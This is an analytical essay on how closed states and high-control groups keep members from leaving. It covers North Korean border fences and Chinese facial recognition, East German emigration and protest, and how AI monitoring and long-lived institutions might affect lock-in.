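North Korea has greatly expanded the physical barriers along its northern border. Human Rights Watch compared satellite images of 321 kilometres of the border from before and after the pandemic began. Fences covered 230 kilometres of this stretch in 2019 and almost all of it by 2022–2023. The government had added nearly 500 kilometres of fencing, much of it in a second or third layer. There were 6,820 guard facilities near the new or improved fences, an average of one every 110 metres. In 2020 guards also received orders to shoot on sight,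 which were still in force in September 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* (2026).

### Catching escapees in China

North Koreans who cross the border into China must still travel thousands of kilometres through the country, usually to reach Laos, Vietnam or Thailand. Facial recognition has made that journey more dangerous. Radio Free Asia's *China’s facial recognition technology hinders North Korean escapees* explains that the Chinese authorities hold photographs of nearly all residents but not of newly arrived North Koreans, so an escapee can stand out because her face has no match. Smugglers have also raised their prices because of the risk.

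Park and Baptista (2024), in *‘Fishing net’*, reviewed more than 100 Chinese government documents for Reuters and found spending on hundreds of facial-recognition cameras along the border, new deportation centres and patrol boats. The 2024 budget for border police in Jilin province set a new target for 18 stations and teams to deal with at least ten undocumented foreigners. Police could earn performance points for deporting 95%. China's foreign ministry said the report was not factual.

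Police have also tried to add North Koreans to their databases. A missionary in contact with about 2,000 escapees told Reuters that more than 90% of those still in China had registered personal and biometric data. Registration could make daily life easier for someone who has lived in a village for years, but it gives police a way to recognize her if she tries to leave.

The Transitional Justice Working Group, a human rights organization in Seoul, estimates that Chinese police arrested about 70% of the people who tried to reach South Korea in the two years to 2024, up from about 20% before. Under the exit rule set out earlier, a 70% risk of arrest would deter even the member with four times as much to gain.

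An arrest can lead to deportation and severe punishment. China sent as many as 600 North Koreans back from its detention centres in October 2023, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that China later sent back 20 of 22 women detained in Inner Mongolia. The other two were pregnant, and the authorities sent them to the homes of the Chinese men who had bought them.

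Shin Ju-ye got out of China by avoiding the surveillance systems that had caught others. She had lived there since the 1990s and refused to register her biometric data when village officials told her to. She then travelled to the Vietnamese border in private vehicles to avoid the cameras at stations, and reached South Korea in 2023. Reuters could not independently confirm her account.

### Why fewer North Koreans reach the South

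South Korea's Ministry of Unification publishes yearly arrivals, which are the best available count of successful defections:

| Year | Men | Women | Total | What had changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2011 | 795 | 1,911 | 2,706 | Kim Jong Un took power in December |
| 2012 | 404 | 1,098 | 1,502 | Tighter border control |
| 2019 | 202 | 845 | 1,047 | Last year before the pandemic |
| 2020 | 72 | 157 | 229 | Border closure, new fences, shooting order |
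| 2021 | 40 | 23 | 63 | Closure continued |
| 2022 | 35 | 32 | 67 | Closure continued |
| 2023 | 32 | 164 | 196 | Border partly reopened in August |
| 2024 | 26 | 210 | 236 | Chinese surveillance increased |
| 2025 | 25 | 198 | 223 | Shooting order still in force |
| 2026, first half | 4 | 59 | 63 | Fell by about a third from the first half of 2025 |

The number of North Koreans arriving in South Korea each year fell by 2,643 between 2011 and 2021, and 63% of that fall came before 2020. Neither the pandemic nor the recent cameras can explain that part. The largest single drop came in 2012, about four years before traffic cameras began appearing in Pyongyang. By 2015 the North Korean government had made bribery riskier by moving border guards around more often, cracking down on smugglers and executing guards who took money to let people cross, according to Human Rights Watch. China had also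 added patrols, barbed wire and ordinary security cameras on its side of the border.

The pandemic then cut the already reduced number of arrivals by 94% in two years. It stopped people from leaving North Korea and made travel hard for those already in China. Arrivals in 2024 were still less than a quarter of the 2019 figure, even though the temporary travel restrictions had ended, which suggests that the restrictions were not the only cause.

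This small recovery was entirely among women, while the number of men continued to fall. Even so, it probably included few new escapes. Officials attributed the rise in 2024 to people who had lived in China and other countries for a long time, according to Asia Business Daily's *236 North Korean Defectors Entered Korea Last Year* (2025). The Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea* also says that recent arrivals had mostly left the North before the pandemic. Annual arrivals are therefore a poor measure of how many people crossed the border that year, and new crossings may have fallen even further than arrivals.

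The arrest estimates allow a rough calculation of how many people tried to get from China to the South. If police caught 20% of them in 2019, the 1,047 arrivals imply about 1,309 attempts (1,047 / 0.8). If police caught 70% in 2024, the 236 arrivals imply about 787 attempts (236 / 0.3). On these figures, attempts fell by 40%, and the chance of success fell from 80% to 30%. If attempts had stayed at their 2019 level and only the arrest rate had changed, about 393 people would have arrived in 2024.

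More arrests in China could therefore account for much of the fall since 2019. But the estimates come from a single organization, and the arrests had several causes besides facial recognition, including quotas, patrols and registration. The cameras may also have deterred some people from trying to leave China, in which case the arrests alone understate the technology's effect.

Fences, guards and the shooting order probably explain most of the fall in new crossings from North Korea. The yearly totals cannot show how much each measure contributed, because the fences and the shooting order came during the border closure. OHCHR concluded only that surveillance technology had "assisted" the North Korean government in increasing its control. Digital monitoring seems to matter more for people who have already reached China.

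People still very occasionally escape North Korea across the land border with South Korea. DW (2026) reports that an overnight crossing was the first such case of 2026.

### Pursuing people who have left

Some governments continue to target people who have left the country. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical attacks, abductions, deportations and similar acts against exiles between 2014 and 2024, which it attributed to 48 governments. The count excludes most threats and online harassment, which are much more common and harder to record.

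Governments can pressure exiles through their families without advanced technology. Chinese police have contacted Uyghurs abroad through their relatives' phones and demanded information or silence. AI could help the police by translating and reading everything exiles post, but the threat works because the relatives are still in Xinjiang.

States can also use identity papers to keep people from leaving for good. Chinese embassies have refused to renew some Uyghurs' passports and told them to go back to Xinjiang. In 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from issuing new passports to citizens abroad. To get a new one, many exiles would have to return to a country where they might be arrested. Without a valid passport, an exile may struggle to work, travel or renew a residence permit.

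Spyware can expose an exile's plans and contacts. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, had been infected with Pegasus spyware. He had been exchanging messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul that October. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, denies that its software played any part in the killing.

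A government's accusation can also lead to an arrest in another country through shared police databases. Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer who had been living in Turkey, flew to Morocco in July 2021. Police arrested him at the airport because China had obtained an Interpol notice against him. Interpol cancelled the notice within weeks, but Morocco kept him in prison for more than three and a half years. It released him in 2025, and he went to the United States.

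## What happens to those who stay when leaving gets harder?

Each departure affects the people who stay. When a critic leaves, the leaders have one fewer opponent, and the remaining critics may find it harder to organize. But everyone who hears about the departure learns that leaving is possible, which may encourage others to leave or protest. East Germany experienced both effects in the 1980s, and its records are detailed enough to measure them.

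### Letting critics go

In its first years East Germany lost about 250,000 people a year to West Germany, most of them young and well educated. The government made emigration illegal in 1952 and built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Departures then fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year, and most of the people the government allowed to leave were retired, ill or disabled.

The government also used emigration to get rid of opponents. HuffPost's *The Largest Human Rights Movement in the East* describes Roland Jahn, who received a 22-month prison sentence in 1982 for displaying the flag of Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement. The following year the government forced him to move to West Germany. He became a journalist there and kept supporting his former colleagues, but he could no longer protest alongside them.

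A government knows who its open critics are, but it has more trouble identifying people who dislike it and will speak up only if enough others do. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, by the political scientist Hans Lueders, argues that exit visas helped East Germany find these people. Officials normally rejected a first application to see whether the applicant would persist. They showed applicants letters from emigrants begging to come back. Applicants and their relatives could lose their jobs or university places.

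Applicants tried to convince officials that they would never accept socialism by quitting their jobs, refusing to vote, tying white ribbons to their car antennas or repeatedly breaking the law. Only people who strongly wanted to leave would do these things, so the applications revealed opponents whom the Stasi had missed because it concentrated on public life, organizations and known dissidents. Between 30% and 45% of autocracies still require exit visas, according to research that Lueders cites.

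### The reform of 1983

In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy. West Germany lent it two billion marks, partly in return for easier emigration, and the Soviet Union pressed it to sign an international agreement that included commitments on reuniting families. That September the government let anyone with family abroad apply for an exit visa. People cited even very distant relatives, and first-time applications rose from an average of 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Over two years, about 65,200 more people left than would have at the earlier rate.

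The government still chose who could go. It gave priority to criminals and political opponents, and hoped that one large wave would end the demand for emigration. About half of emigrants in the first half of 1983 were pensioners or former prisoners, but a year later three-quarters were of working age.

Lueders tested whether the plan had worked using the state's own crime database, which included attempts to cross the border illegally, a political crime. Crime might have changed across the whole country for other reasons, so he used difference-in-differences. He compared the change in counties that had lost an above-median share of their people in 1984 with the change in the other counties. For example, if border crimes rose by 30 in a high-emigration county and by 10 in a low-emigration one, the estimated effect of emigration would be an increase of 20.

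| Outcome | Effect in 1985 | Average effect in the later years studied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary crimes, such as theft | −5.7% | −9.2% |
| Border-related crimes | −15% | More than +200% |
| Other political crimes | −12.7% | No clear change |
| Petitions about exit visas | No data | +51% |

The departures seemed at first to have calmed the places people left, but by 1987 many more people in those places were trying to cross the border. Across the country, the number of people recorded for border crimes rose from about 5,000 a year before the wave to more than 13,200 a year afterwards, an average that includes 1985 as well as 1987 to 1989. Stricter policing could have produced more recorded crimes, but it would also have reduced the number of successful illegal crossings, which rose from 800 to 2,300 a year by the government's own count.

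The evidence for a calming effect is weaker. The fall in ordinary crime disappears after adjusting for population, so it may only show that fewer people were left to commit crimes. The rise in border crimes remains after the same adjustment. Officials did not choose emigrants at random, which could have distorted the comparison, but border crimes had followed similar trends in both sets of counties before the wave.

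Lueders gives two reasons why the departures led to more attempts to leave. Emigrants in the West could help friends and relatives back home, and their former neighbours had learned that defying the state could get them a visa. An internal government report estimated that each permitted exit produced one or two new applicants. At that rate, the government could never clear the queue by approving applications.

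Better prospects in the West also encouraged East Germans to try to leave. In *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, Horz and Marbach (2020) compared occupations whose prospects in the two Germanies had changed by different amounts. They found that as opportunities in the West improved, more East Germans went to prison for trying to cross the border.

### Leaving and protesting in 1989

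Hirschman originally treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, because people who can leave have less reason to stay and complain. East Germany seemed to fit this theory. People there could emigrate to another German state that gave them citizenship at once, and they protested less than Poles or Hungarians did. But in 1989, emigration and protest grew together. Hirschman revised the theory to account for this in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993).

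Hungary began to dismantle its border fence with Austria in May 1989 and opened the border to East Germans on 11 September. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) reports that 15,000 of them reached the West within three days. Meanwhile, people waiting for permission to emigrate gathered outside a church in Leipzig and chanted "We want out". In Hirschman's account, quoted in the essay *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*, one person answered on 4 September, "I'm staying here." A week later a crowd was chanting "We're staying here", meaning they would stay and demand reform. The two camps were somewhat hostile at first but eventually joined under the slogan "We are the people".

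A similar change took five days in Dresden. Police brutally cleared would-be emigrants from around the railway station, which led to riots and more demonstrations. On 8 October protesters held a sit-in near the station and won permission to appoint representatives. Demonstrations in Leipzig grew from 25,000 people on 2 October to 120,000 two weeks later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

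Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the exodus gave protesters a focal point, an event everyone knew about and could respond to. The exodus showed that the state was losing control and that many other people were unhappy. But Gehlbach cites a study by Pfaff and a colleague which found that places with more emigration had more protest only up to a point. Beyond that, more emigration went with less protest, probably because too many potential protesters had left.

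The exodus was only one cause of the protests. The Soviet Union had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 it did not intervene when Poland and Hungary reformed, so protest seemed less dangerous just as leaving became easier.

### How one departure leads to another

A simple example shows how a few departures can start many more. Suppose a group has ten members who would all like to leave. The first is willing to go alone. The second will go once she has seen one person leave, the third once he has seen two, and so on up to the tenth, who will go only after the other nine. What happens depends on what the leaders do:

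| What the leaders do | Members who leave |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, so everyone sees each departure | 10 |
| Conceal the fifth departure | 5 |
| Conceal the first departure | 1 |
| Stop the first member from leaving | 0 |

All ten members want the same thing in every row. A departure would be hard to hide in a commune, because everyone would notice an empty place at dinner, but a large organization could say that the missing person had moved to another branch. In East Germany, news of departures spread mostly by word of mouth, which may be why the later increase in border crimes was concentrated in the counties that had lost the most people.

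Now suppose the second member is slightly more cautious and waits for two departures instead of one. The first member leaves, and the other nine stay. Before anyone left, an outsider could not have told this group apart from the one that emptied.

The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. The government can then seem secure, but its support may suddenly collapse when a minor event makes the opposition look a little stronger. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that people dislike hiding what they want. They may therefore be quick to stop once it seems safe.

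### What AI monitoring could change

Nobody seems to have tested how AI monitoring affects a chain of departures, but the East German evidence and the example of the ten members support two inferences.

Leaders who read their members' messages could learn who is unhappy without letting anyone go. East Germany had to offer a real chance of leaving to get its hidden opponents to apply, and each person who left encouraged others. However, a complaint to a friend is a less reliable sign of serious discontent than a visa application that meant giving up a career, because the person complaining may only have had a bad day.

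Leaders could also interrupt the first few departures. Suppose they catch each of the ten members with probability *q* when that member tries to leave, and one failure breaks the chain because the next member is still waiting to see another departure. The average number who get out is

(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)¹⁰

If the leaders catch one in ten of those who try to leave, about 5.9 members get out on average. If they catch four in ten, only about 1.5 do. Each attempt is a third less likely to succeed, but departures fall by three-quarters, because when someone is caught, everyone who was waiting to follow stays too.

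AI might also make departures easier to conceal. A large organization could use a former member's old messages to write convincing new ones in her name, so that distant friends believed she was still there. This scenario is conjecture, and one phone call from her could expose the deception.

A group that stops departures in this way keeps its unhappy members, and its leaders may misread their silence. Pfaff wrote in his book that such a situation "creates a false sense of security for rulers" (quoted in Holy-Disorder, 2009, *The 'voice' of protest and the 'exit' of emigration*). Accurate monitoring could in principle warn leaders that members are unhappy. But leaders could use the warning to silence those members instead of addressing the cause, or ignore it, as East Germany's leaders often ignored the Stasi's reports.

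### When leaders no longer need members' work

The exodus of 1989 hurt East Germany's leaders partly because they needed the people who were leaving. In October the ruling party declared on the front page of its newspaper that "socialism needs everybody". By early November about 10,000 people were leaving each day. Bleiker describes how hospitals, public transport and factories struggled or stopped working, and the army units sent to help could not replace the missing staff.

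If AI could do the members' work, members would gain less by threatening to leave. This is an inference from Gehlbach's model of exit and voice, which does not mention AI. Suppose that leaders and members together produce 100, but each side would have only 20 if the members left. Members who have not organized get 20, just enough to keep them from leaving. Members who organize can also bargain over the other 60, which would be lost if they left. If the two sides split it evenly, the members get 20 + 30 = 50. Organizing therefore gains them 30, so it is worthwhile if it uses up 20.

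Now suppose AI does much of the work, so that the leaders would still have 60 without the members. Only 20 would be lost if the two sides parted, and half of that is 10. Organizing still costs the members 20, so they keep quiet and accept 20. In general, they organize only if

cost of organizing < (100 − what members get by leaving − what leaders keep without them) / 2

As the leaders become less dependent on members' work, the right side shrinks. In the example, the members got 30 after subtracting what they lose by organizing, and now they get 20, although their prospects outside have not changed. If AI also took jobs outside, members would get less than 20 by leaving, and the leaders could give them even less and still keep them.

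Gehlbach describes a real case, not involving AI, in which many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly accepted long delays in their wages. The delays were concentrated at firms that dominated the local job market and had little reason to fear that workers would leave. The workers could expect to gain little by bargaining, so they had less reason to organize.

Leaders who don't need members' work also have less reason to stop them from leaving. If the leaders in the example could produce 90 without the members, they would do better to let them go, since keeping them would take at least 20 and leave the leaders with no more than 80. A commune member with no savings could then be expelled with nowhere to live.

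People would keep more bargaining power with a religious leader who wants followers than with an employer who wants labour. AI can keep a church's accounts but can't replace its congregation, so the leader would still lose something when members left.

### Can people with no way out still win concessions?

Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disputes the idea that people have power only if they can leave. He criticizes Gehlbach's model and a later one by Clark, Golder and Golder for largely ignoring how people come to organize. In his view, people are more likely to organize when they cannot escape a problem individually. If a dictator makes water five times more expensive, for example, nobody can stop drinking it. A few people protest, others see that they are not alone, and the protest can grow quickly. People who rarely move away also get to know one another well, which makes it easier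 to act together.

Protest can also influence leaders without threatening to overthrow them, because they learn from it. A ruler who is unsure how much people will pay for water might raise the price in stages and stop when they begin to organize. Even a ruler who only wants to collect as much tax as possible has a reason to listen, since farmers ruined by high taxes can't pay the next year.

Schoppa expects leaders to respond most when leaving is either very easy or impossible. In between, leaving is too hard for most people to use as a threat, but the possibility still discourages them from organizing. If he is right, making it slightly easier to leave a closed group could help those who go while weakening those who stay. East Germany before 1989 may have been in this middle range. Poles, who had no equivalent of West Germany to move to, built a mass opposition movement years earlier. But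 they also had the support of the Catholic Church, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to leave.

Clark, Golder and Golder argue instead that a government gives way only to people whom it needs and who can realistically leave. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have moved its money abroad. Few members of a high-control organization have such leverage. Schoppa's prediction is based on theory, and he says researchers still need to test it with experiments and observational studies.

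His argument also depends on two conditions that AI monitoring could remove. Members need to find one another before the leaders find them, and the leaders need to learn something from the protest. Software that reads messages could identify the first few organizers and show leaders how much members will tolerate before protesting. North Koreans can hardly leave, but close surveillance has helped prevent them from organizing open opposition. Tied farm workers who share a dormitory have a better chance of protesting successfully, since they know one another and their employer needs the harvest. They could still plan a strike in person if their employer read their phones, but not if it also recorded the dormitory.

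## How long could an AI-assisted closed group last?

A group that stops its members from leaving this year may still lose them over the next fifty years, or keep them while its beliefs change. Research on lock-in is mostly about whether AI could keep a government or an ideology in place for millions of years. Some of that reasoning also applies to much smaller groups, such as a sect or a commune, but the boldest claims do not.

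### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) calls a feature of the world stable if it is very likely to persist for a very long time. A feature becomes locked in at a particular moment if its long-run fate was uncertain before then and only a few outcomes remain likely afterwards. These probabilities are the ones an extremely well-informed observer would assign, so leaders do not lock in their rule just by being sure it will last forever.

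The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoided this definition because it depends on who can change what. Suppose the elders of a commune could abolish a rule tomorrow, but their upbringing makes it very unlikely that they or their successors ever will. It is unclear whether Ord's definition covers this rule, but the later definition does.

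In small-scale lock-in, a single group's rule or beliefs become very likely to persist for generations while the world around it changes. Lock-in can fail because the group dies out or because it survives with different beliefs. The Hutterites have existed since 1528, but they gave up common property, their defining practice, for about forty years in the nineteenth century.

### Why regimes have not lasted

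Finnveden and his co-authors list four things that have brought down or transformed governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could weaken all four. Small groups face similar threats in each category.

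Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also undermine a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A sect faces similar pressures from the society and legal system around it. *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (Barker 2014) describes how a British custody trial forced the Children of God to denounce some of its founder's teachings. AI filters might hide the attractions of life outside, but they could not stop a court from intervening. If an assistant had recorded every confession and every member's movements, those records might even provide evidence against the leaders.

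When a leader dies, the successor may want something different. Caplan thought this was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. However, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing. Almost all the well-known founders of the new religions of the 1960s and 1970s have now died. Barker notes that their successors were seldom as charismatic, and that the groups often became more accountable and predictable.

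A chatbot built from a founder's sermons could keep answering questions after his death. Scripture already preserves a founder's words, but nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares having an AGI interpret a constitution to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and letting them decide. Today's models could only guess what a dead founder would have said. His successors could also change the chatbot's instructions, so it would protect his teaching only as long as they wanted.

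New technology changes which values spread. Farming gathered people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. A world government could in theory halt new technology, or even philosophy, to keep its values from drifting, but a sect could ban troubling arguments only among its own members. Its software could block the arguments it recognized, but outsiders would keep producing new ones.

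Rebels usually need soldiers or officials to join them or stand aside, and a regime that gave those jobs to loyal AI systems would remove that danger. Religious rebels more often leave and start their own church. According to Barker, the Latter-day Saints and the Worldwide Church of God have each had more than 400 such splits. Monitoring might expose a faction early. But if the group kept many copies of its founder's chatbot in case of accidents, a breakaway faction could easily take one, and both sides would then claim to speak for him.

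### A group with a stronger neighbour

The claim that an institution could last for millions of years depends on the institution having no rival. Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power and can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs. Those systems would stop anyone from building dangerous weapons, founding a competing power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would be feasible with AGI, but do not claim that anyone is likely to do it.

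A closed group might match a dominant institution's control over its own members. Reading members' messages is already cheap, and 600 people are easier to watch than eight billion. But the group has no power over the outside world. A dominant institution could rely on slow, heavily tested AI because it could ban anything better, whereas a closed group couldn't stop its neighbours from using better AI. The group also has to buy electricity, medicine and computer parts, and the state can take its land or its children.

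Suppose AI removed every internal threat to a group, but in each decade there was a 3% chance that a war, a court or a hostile government would destroy it. Its chance of surviving 500 years would be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. If the risk fell to 1% a decade, its chance of survival would rise to about 61%. Changes in the host society could therefore matter more than further improvements in monitoring.

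A group can reduce this risk by spreading out or moving. Many Hutterites left the United States for Canada during the First World War to escape hostility towards Germans and the imprisonment of conscientious objectors. A single local authority could end the way of life of a group on an isolated farm with one computer, but not that of the Amish, who live in 33 American states and three Canadian provinces.

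A closed state has an army and no host society, so it is closer to the institution in the argument than a sect is. But it still has neighbours that can invade it, trade with it or take in people who escape.

### How long communes last

Most communes have not come close to lasting for generations. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Only 17% of the secular ones survived for ten years, compared with 63% of the religious ones. In earlier work on commitment, Kanter counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, and every commune in her sample that did so was religious.

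Strict rules may partly explain why some closed groups last longer than others. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined the taboos and ritual requirements of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but secular ones did not. Iannaccone argued that strict rules work by keeping out half-hearted members. If so, enforcing them with software could backfire, because punctual prayer doesn't show who is devoted when an app makes everyone pray on time.

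Bader and colleagues found less evidence that religion or strictness helps modern communes last. Of the 454 communes they traced from a 1995 directory, 85 (19%) had disbanded by 2000. Religious communes survived more often than others (86% compared with 78%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, which they could do for 233 communes. Communes that were older, larger or owned their land were more likely to survive. Joining fees and shared income made no clear difference.

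A loss of 19% in five years is about 4% a year, so half of the communes would be gone after 17 years. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers left out 96 communes they could not trace. If all of those had folded too, half would be gone in less than nine years. But communes that have already lasted a long time are less likely to fail, so the oldest ones should last longer than either estimate.

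The directory accepted only non-violent groups that let members leave, and it did not cover traditional monasteries or Hutterite colonies. Its figures therefore better indicate how fragile communal life is in general than how long a high-control organization lasts. Monitoring would not prevent some causes of dissolution, such as a landlord selling a commune's farm.

### What the leaving rate implies

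If a constant share *r* of members leaves each year and nobody joins, half of them are gone after

ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*) years

| Share leaving each year | Years until half are gone | Left from 1,000 after a century |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7 | 0 |
| 5% | 14 | 6 |
| 2% | 34 | 133 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 606 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 905 |

If monitoring cut the departure rate from 2% to 0.5%, the group would take four times as long to lose half its members. But the table doesn't include deaths. A group with no converts and no children disappears within a lifetime even if nobody leaves. The last member of the Panacea Society, an English religious group, died in 2012.

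For a group that lasts, births usually matter more than the yearly leaving rate. If each couple has *c* children and a share *s* of them stay, each generation is *cs* / 2 times as large as the one before, assuming everyone who stays marries within the group.

The Amish have grown quickly without AI because they have large families and most of their children join the church. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates the Amish population of North America at 421,200, up from about 318,390 in 2017. It reports that families average five or more children and that 85% or more of those children join the church. The centre's director, Steve Nolt, told WYSU (2024) that families have six or seven children and that nearly 90% of them join. With six children per family and 85% retention, each generation is 6 × 0.85 / 2 = 2.55 times as large as the last. At that rate, a community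 of 600 people, the size of Gloriavale, would grow to about 25,000 in four generations.

The next table shows how much better retention would help groups with different family sizes.

| Children per couple | Retention needed to avoid shrinking | Growth per generation at 50% retention | At 85% | At 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100% | ×0.50 | ×0.85 | ×0.95 |
| 3 | 67% | ×0.75 | ×1.28 | ×1.43 |
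| 4.5 | 44% | ×1.13 | ×1.91 | ×2.14 |
| 6 | 33% | ×1.50 | ×2.55 | ×2.85 |

A group with six children per couple grows even if half the children leave, so it hardly needs AI to survive. A group with two children per couple shrinks even at 95% retention, though much more slowly than at 50%. AI could matter most for groups with birth rates in between. With three children per couple, a group shrinks by a quarter each generation at 50% retention but grows by more than a quarter at 85%.

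### Why some groups keep their children

Retention varies a lot even among the Amish. Fewer than 6% of children leave the most traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive ones, according to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. Traditional groups live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating. Progressive families live much like members of neighbouring churches that allow cars, so leaving is a smaller step for their children. This fits the idea that isolation keeps people in, but the groups also differ in schooling, work and strictness.

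Contact with outsiders does not always make people more likely to leave. In the Amish settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, most men now work for wages instead of farming. Yet the share of children who left the church fell from about 30% among those born in the late 1920s to 5% among those born in the 1960s.

The Hutterites kept 98% of their children into the 1970s, Nolt told Anabaptist World. Retention is lower now, though he doubts it is still falling. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that births per woman fell from more than 10 in the mid-twentieth century to 4.8 by 1990. The number of colonies rose by 12.6% between 2009 and 2024, and at that pace it would take almost 90 years to double. The Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Smaller families probably explain much of the difference.

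The Canadian Encyclopedia says that most young Hutterites who left used to come back, and suggests that phones and the internet may be changing this. If so, the share who ever leave would understate the loss. The Amish figure has a similar weakness. It counts young people who join, but the Young Center's *Population Growth* notes that a few members leave after baptism.

Differences in retention can also make a whole population stricter without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a traditional and a progressive group start at the same size and both have six children per couple, but the traditional group keeps 94% of its children and the progressive group keeps 50%. After four generations the traditional group is about 12 times as large. A reader of MacAskill's summary raised a related objection to lock-in, asking whether natural selection would continue among several long-lived institutions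 with conflicting values. Among closed groups, selection would favour those that raised and kept the most children. If AI tools improved retention, groups that used them would make up a growing share of the total, although any single group might still fail.

### How movements soften

A group can grow without keeping its original demands. Barker observes that new religions tend to change faster than old ones, and that even a movement that wants to stay the same has to change to do so. Much of the pressure to change comes from children. Leaders can expel a difficult convert but not a difficult young child, and children take time and money that the group used to spend on its mission.

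The first children born into a movement often feel it treated them badly and leave, as most of the Unification Church's did. Later children are more likely to stay if the group becomes considerably less demanding. Some eventually take over the leadership and drop beliefs and practices their parents thought essential. Members who once lived communally and worked full time for such movements now tend to live in ordinary families and have outside jobs.

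Leaders of closed groups often have to choose between relaxing a rule and losing the young people who resent it. AI that detected doubts early or made leaving harder might let them keep both the rule and the young people, at least for a while. An AI tutor could also make strict schooling easier on parents.

But the children who stayed would still grow up and inherit the group, and might control its software. A generation that resented the monitoring could switch it off. For the original rule to last, each generation would have to want to impose it on the next, as most Amish parents seem to do without any software. Barker also points out that the internet lets members talk to one another and to former members without going through their leaders, so technology has so far both strengthened and weakened leaders' control.

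### Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000

The most detailed forecast of small-scale lock-in is a 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagines a Christian homeschooling group that still meets every Wednesday in the year 3000 and teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

Shlegeris first sets aside several larger dangers. He assumes that AI does not seize power, that no person or government uses it to rule everyone else, and that the wealth it creates is shared widely enough that nobody needs a job. He also assumes that governments neither require AI to expose people to other views nor allow unlimited isolation, and instead muddle through with something like today's rules. The rest of the scenario has five premises:

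1. **The outside world becomes frightening.** AI produces addictive media, speeds up cultural change and makes it worthwhile to manipulate ordinary people one at a time.
2. **Isolation becomes easy.** AI can write thousands of good novels that fit a family's values, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.
3. **Isolation becomes cheap.** Children no longer need outside qualifications or contacts to make a living.
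4. **The elders stop dying.** Medicine ends ageing, so the people who made the rules can go on enforcing them.
5. **People choose isolation.** Most believers would rather keep a belief at the centre of their lives than follow a general principle of believing whatever they would believe if they knew more.

Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI how contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI answers that members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and recommends filters, lessons and monitoring. Shlegeris is not confident that this will happen, but he thinks his colleagues are too optimistic.

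The second premise has the most support today. Filtered phones, accountability apps and chatbots that follow a doctrine all exist, though reporters got past one strict filter within minutes. The first premise is a forecast. In experiments so far, a single conversation with an AI usually changes opinions modestly, and much of the effect fades within months. Parents may still act on the fear of manipulation before anyone has measured the danger.

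The third premise could work against the group. If everyone receives an income without working, a strict upbringing has fewer drawbacks, but leaving also becomes easier. Claire Headley had no money to fall back on when she left the Sea Organization, and a guaranteed income would have solved that problem. The effect would depend largely on whether the money went to each adult or into a shared fund controlled by the leaders.

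Ending ageing would remove the problem of succession, but it would also give people much longer to change their minds. If a group had 1,000 ageless members in 2025, nobody joined and 0.5% left each year, about eight would remain in 3000. At 0.1% a year, about 377 would remain. The departure rate might fall as doubters left, and children could replace those who went. To last that long without children, the group would need to lose a far smaller share of its members each year than groups like the Unification Church have.

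The fifth premise is about what people want, and the evidence is mixed. Many Haredim accept filters willingly, and most Amish children choose baptism. But tens of thousands of Haredim have left, and people who grew up with a single set of ideas may not know what they are refusing. Shlegeris's friends expect believers who reflect carefully to let their beliefs change. He replies that most people value truth-seeking less than his friends do and would switch to an AI that agreed with them.

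### Would an honest chatbot get through?

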